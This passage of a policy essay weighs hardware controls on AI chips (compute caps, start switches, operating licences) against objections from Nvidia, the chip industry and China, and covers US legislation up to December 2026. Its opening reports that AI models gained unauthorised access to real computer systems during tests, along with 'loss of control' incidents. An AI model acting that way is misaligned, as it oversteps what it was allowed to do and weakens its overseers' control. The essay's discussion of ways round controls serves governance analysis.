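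Anthropic also decided on its own to stop and restart work. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August most of the tasks had resumed, while some were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

These pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes slow down at their own expense. OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delay to its research. But a company can also lift a pause it has imposed on itself. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The replacement policy includes a public list of safety goals, but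 GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments.

Outsiders have gained some influence since the summer. The US government learned of Astra's delay because OpenAI chose to inform it. By November, California had sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that it called a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four assessors began that month, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The assessors can publish findings, within limits, but the announced terms don't give them the power to stop a run. The blogger thezvi says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

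A start switch wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack in July, because the attack happened during a test of existing models, not during training. Signatories could have delayed the restarts on 28 August and 1 October. Anthropic's leaders say they want a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry as soon as possible. They don't specify a hardware lock, and a law requiring an outside review before each restart could have much of the same effect in countries that can enforce it.

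## Objections from chip makers and governments

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members earn more than 99% of the US industry's revenue, answered the US government's question about networking limits in January 2024, in one paragraph of a long submission. The government had asked for designs, costs and development times, and the association offered none. It warned that the harm would go well beyond the cost of the mechanism, because foreign customers worried about privacy and US government surveillance would avoid American chips that had one. It also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could track semiconductors this way, since the industry ships over a trillion a year.

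The last point is weak. The trillion chips include those in cars and washing machines. At the share Sastry and colleagues estimate, at most 2.5 million of them would be data-centre AI chips. A fixed set also doesn't require tracking, and slowing a pod's connections to outside chips doesn't reveal what its owner is doing.

The objection about customers is harder to dismiss. Buyers can't easily tell a chip that only limits its own links from one that also reports on its owner, so they may distrust even a harmless mechanism.

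### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The industry's most detailed objection to disabling mechanisms is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published in August 2025. Nvidia denies that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) and argues that they never should. It says a hardwired switch would be a flaw that the owner can't remove and a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia does accept optional software that the customer controls.

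When Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips, it again said that its chips have no remote shut-off, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

In part of its statement, Nvidia objects to secret backdoors, but neither a compute cap nor a start switch needs to be secret. Manufacturers could publish the design and tell every buyer about it. Nvidia also lists uses of its processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles, but both proposals concern data-centre chips.

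Its stronger argument is that a central control creates a single point of failure. How much damage a failure could do depends on the design:

| Mechanism | What a thief with the authority's keys could do | What happens if the authority goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Nothing, because no authority controls the chips after sale | Nothing |
| Adjustable cap with expiring permissions | Raise the limits, or lower them and break up working clusters | Large clusters split into small ones |
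| Start switch | Approve forbidden runs, with enough keys | New large runs wait, while finished models keep working |
| Operating licence | Keep smuggled chips running | Chips slow down or stop as their licences expire |

A stolen licence key is less dangerous than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, because the thief can issue licences but can't cancel those that chips already have. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to block renewals, and long licences make that difficult. If licences last 30 days and chips renew them with 15 days left, the attacker must keep the service offline for 15 days before the first chip stops.

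Mistakes may be a bigger risk than attacks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A bug in a licence check could do the same to AI chips, and long-lasting licences wouldn't prevent this if the chips misread them.

Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. Each call carried a data field from which the government could recover the call's secret key. To do this it needed a number unique to the chip, and two federal agencies each held half of it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked the field with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that the government couldn't read.

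Nvidia cites the Clipper chip's flaws as a danger to users, but one of those flaws let the chip's owner escape the control rather than letting outsiders listen in. Such an escape is also the main technical worry about caps and start switches. Clipper better supports Nvidia's argument about trust, because the chip sold poorly and splitting the key between two agencies of the same government gave foreign buyers little reason to feel safer.

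### Cost and feasibility

Built-in controls also use money and computing power. The published estimates for the circuits are modest. Encrypted links might take up 3% of a cluster's computing power, which is worth $30 million on a $1 billion cluster. Delaying a new generation of chips could cost a manufacturer far more, but nobody has published an estimate of that.

The only official cost estimate is for a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, a US bill to verify where exported AI chips are. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would require $12 million in federal spending up to 2031, not including what manufacturers would spend.

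In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association also objected that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical talks by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

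Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software to verify the location and identity of their chips. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

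Nvidia's method for locating chips uses the time messages take to travel between a chip and the company's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a message and gets the chip's signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has had to travel there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. A chip in Shanghai therefore couldn't pass for one in Singapore, 3,800 kilometres away, unless somebody had extracted its secret key and moved it to a machine there.

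This is good reason to be sceptical when the industry calls a requirement infeasible, but it is little evidence that caps or start switches are feasible. A location check needs a software update and an occasional signed message, whereas a cap has to restrict the chip's traffic constantly, against the owner's wishes, and a start switch has to recognise which jobs belong together.

### Customers who buy elsewhere

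More than 80% of US semiconductor sales go to foreign customers, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and in 2022 China alone accounted for 35%. American companies use the revenue from these sales to pay for their research. The association reports that even customers unaffected by the export rules have begun to avoid American parts because they fear unpredictable future rules.

It also argues that if controls cover only the most advanced chips, a foreign competitor faces a small market and a difficult technical task. If they extend to less powerful products, the competitor gains a large market where American companies can't sell, and the investment becomes worthwhile. A cap on every exported AI chip might have a similar effect by giving any manufacturer of uncapped chips a selling point.

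Losing customers would weaken the cap as well as reduce American profits. A buyer who replaces 10,000 capped Nvidia chips with 20,000 slower Chinese ones can connect them all at full speed.

How many buyers would leave depends on their alternatives. In November 2026, Nvidia required new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia evidently expects them to accept monitoring in exchange for supply. But Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip or change how it behaves. No manufacturer has tested whether buyers would accept a system that can do either.

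*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the annual defence bill, contains a version of the Chip Security Act with a waiver. The Commerce Department would have to compare American chips with foreign ones every year. It could suspend the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if ordinary export controls couldn't deal with the foreign chips. It would first have to send Congress a quantitative analysis. A law that required compute caps would need a similar provision, because the case for a cap depends on few uncapped chips being available.

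### China and the H20

China offers the clearest example of a government objecting to control through hardware. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber's statement appeared the following week, in English and Chinese.

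Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contains such functions, but some American politicians wanted them in future chips. In May 2025 Foster announced a bill that would require US regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unauthorised ones from starting up, according to TechRider.ro's *Reuters*, a Romanian account of his interview with the news agency. A Chinese official who read about the plan could reasonably ask whether Washington would be able to control Nvidia's next chip.

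China has since moved further towards using its own chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. When President Trump said a month later that he would allow exports of the more powerful H200, TRT World reported that analysts doubted China would let companies buy it. A year later, Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had also stopped selling the H200 there.

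Fear of a hidden switch is only one possible reason for this policy. China has wanted its own chip industry for much longer, and US export controls gave it a pressing reason to build one. It might well choose domestic chips even if it trusted Nvidia.

### Why a state might refuse

A government that relies on chips another country can disable has to consider that country's interests in every serious dispute. The other country has this influence even if it never disables the chips, because both governments know when the licences expire. Ukraine depends in a similar way on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for government users. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 President Zelenskyy said limits on Starshield were hampering his country's defences against drones, and that SpaceX denied limiting it.

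Remote locks can also help the weaker side. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, and CNN reported that the dealer locked it remotely so the thieves couldn't use it. That lock helped the rightful owner because the owner's side controlled it, but a country that buys AI chips with an American licence check would not control the lock on its own chips.

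The fear of being cut off from abroad applies fully only to operating licences, yet those are the easiest of these mechanisms to build. It is a much weaker objection to a fixed set of chips, because nobody can shut down a capped pod from abroad. The buyer mostly loses the ability to build something bigger. A start switch lets others block new large training runs, but existing models keep working.

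Two rival governments could each hold a signing key. An ordinary operating licence would need a signature from only one of them, so neither could shut down the other's hospitals and banks. A large training run would need both signatures, so each could stop the other's most dangerous projects. Both would give up the freedom to train frontier models without the other's consent.

Under that arrangement, Washington could no longer use operating licences against smuggling, because Beijing could sign them. The arrangement would also have to cover chips in both countries. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, which is natural for an export control but gives a foreign government nothing in return for accepting the requirements.

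Publishing the chip's design would address another worry, that the chip contains an undisclosed switch. Engineers from every country could read the design, but they would also have to check that the factory followed it. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could secretly weaken a chip's random number generator by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors without altering the wiring. A start switch relies on random numbers to keep owners from reusing old approvals. Other researchers later found that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, though a thorough inspection destroys the chip.

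Each country could instead supply its own small security chip. The AI chip would need a signal from the local security chip for ordinary work and signals from both security chips for a large run. A hidden fault in the foreign security chip could then block only large runs, which the foreign government could veto anyway. Each side would need less trust in the other's factories, but both would still have to trust that the AI chip does not run without the required signals.

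### Selling limited chips instead of none

Supporters of hardware limits answer the commercial objection by comparing the sale of a limited chip with no sale, which would send the revenue to a competitor. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act in the U.S. House of Representatives similarly suggests that security mechanisms could make export controls more flexible and let partner countries receive larger shipments with less delay.

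Huizenga's 2026 text would require the Commerce Department to send Congress any recommendations it has for relaxing the rules on where such chips may go, but it doesn't promise an exemption. A manufacturer would therefore have to pay for a mechanism before knowing what it would get in return. The bureau's 2023 idea of exempting capped chips from the controls altogether offered a much clearer reward.

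A bargain of this kind with China looks unlikely for now. The Chinese government has objected to the mere possibility that chips could be tracked, and it would have to let companies buy chips with an American limit built in. The US government would also have to accept that buyers can combine capped pods through low-communication training or use them to serve models. Congress is moving towards an outright ban. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would stop sales to China for at least 18 months of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

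Conditional sales seem more promising in countries that Washington doesn't fully trust but doesn't want to shut out. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely through data centres abroad. A company in Malaysia that offered to install capped chips would have something to bargain with when it applied for a licence. The cap would limit what Chinese customers could train on the chips, though they could still rent them.

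### Laws and agreements by December 2026

No measure that the US government had adopted by early December 2026 was a networking cap or a start switch. The closest ones concern where chips are and who may use them:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the final defence bill, but not yet passed | Sellers would have to verify that exported chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations |
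| AI Overwatch Act | The same | Would block the sale of more powerful chips to China and restrict remote access |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Issued on 16 November as an interim rule | Exporters need licences for five more countries |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Announced on 30 November as company policy | Some foreign cloud companies must verify location and identity |

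The Chip Security Act has become milder since Foster described his plan. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it with Foster and six others on 15 May 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that did not require chips to have location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

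Under Huizenga's June 2026 text, the Commerce Department can choose among inspections, signed statements from reliable companies, and signal-based location checks. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the signal-based checks are the hardest of the three to evade, and that CSET also found them the cheapest.

The text also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area.) A compute cap hinders a chip's capability by design, and a start switch does so until the signatures arrive, so the Act wouldn't require either.

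It is less clear whether the clause would forbid such mechanisms. On a plain reading, it only means that Congress isn't requiring them. Another part tells the department to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips and allows it to require better mechanisms later. A future administration could try to use that power to require something stronger, though manufacturers would surely cite the clause in court.

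The timetable is slow. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026 with the deadlines in the June text, the department would report on possible mechanisms by July 2027 and require them by the end of that year. It would assess stronger ones by the end of 2028 and could take until the end of 2030 to require them.

The September 2026 White House accord with leading AI companies is voluntary and mainly covers internal controls and outside audits, so it doesn't require anyone to build either mechanism. The United States and China agreed that same month to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks would be the natural place to negotiate a shared start switch, but the agreement to hold them doesn't give either country a veto.

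### Supporters who want a way to stop

Some people support hardware controls because these controls could help halt AI development. Rehman (2026), a campaigner who says she has no legal experience, makes this case in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She complains that the March 2026 version of the act calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which gives an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The worry is realistic. According to Exame, US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors.

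Rehman's larger aim is a treaty. The Act would allow the Commerce Department to record where every exported AI chip is and who uses it, and she wants that record to be compulsory because it could later help verify an international agreement. Inspectors would need such a record, but a record of exports would leave out the chips inside the United States, where many of the largest clusters are.

In a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies call for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A start switch would be one such tool, but so would a treaty with inspections or a law that requires outside approval. An argument for pacing development therefore doesn't by itself justify changing the chips.

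These hopes give manufacturers and foreign buyers some reason to see location checks as a first step. According to Infobae, Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify an operating licence before it could connect. If the US government alone issued those licences, foreign buyers would depend on it in the way they fear most, without the shared control that might make that dependence acceptable.
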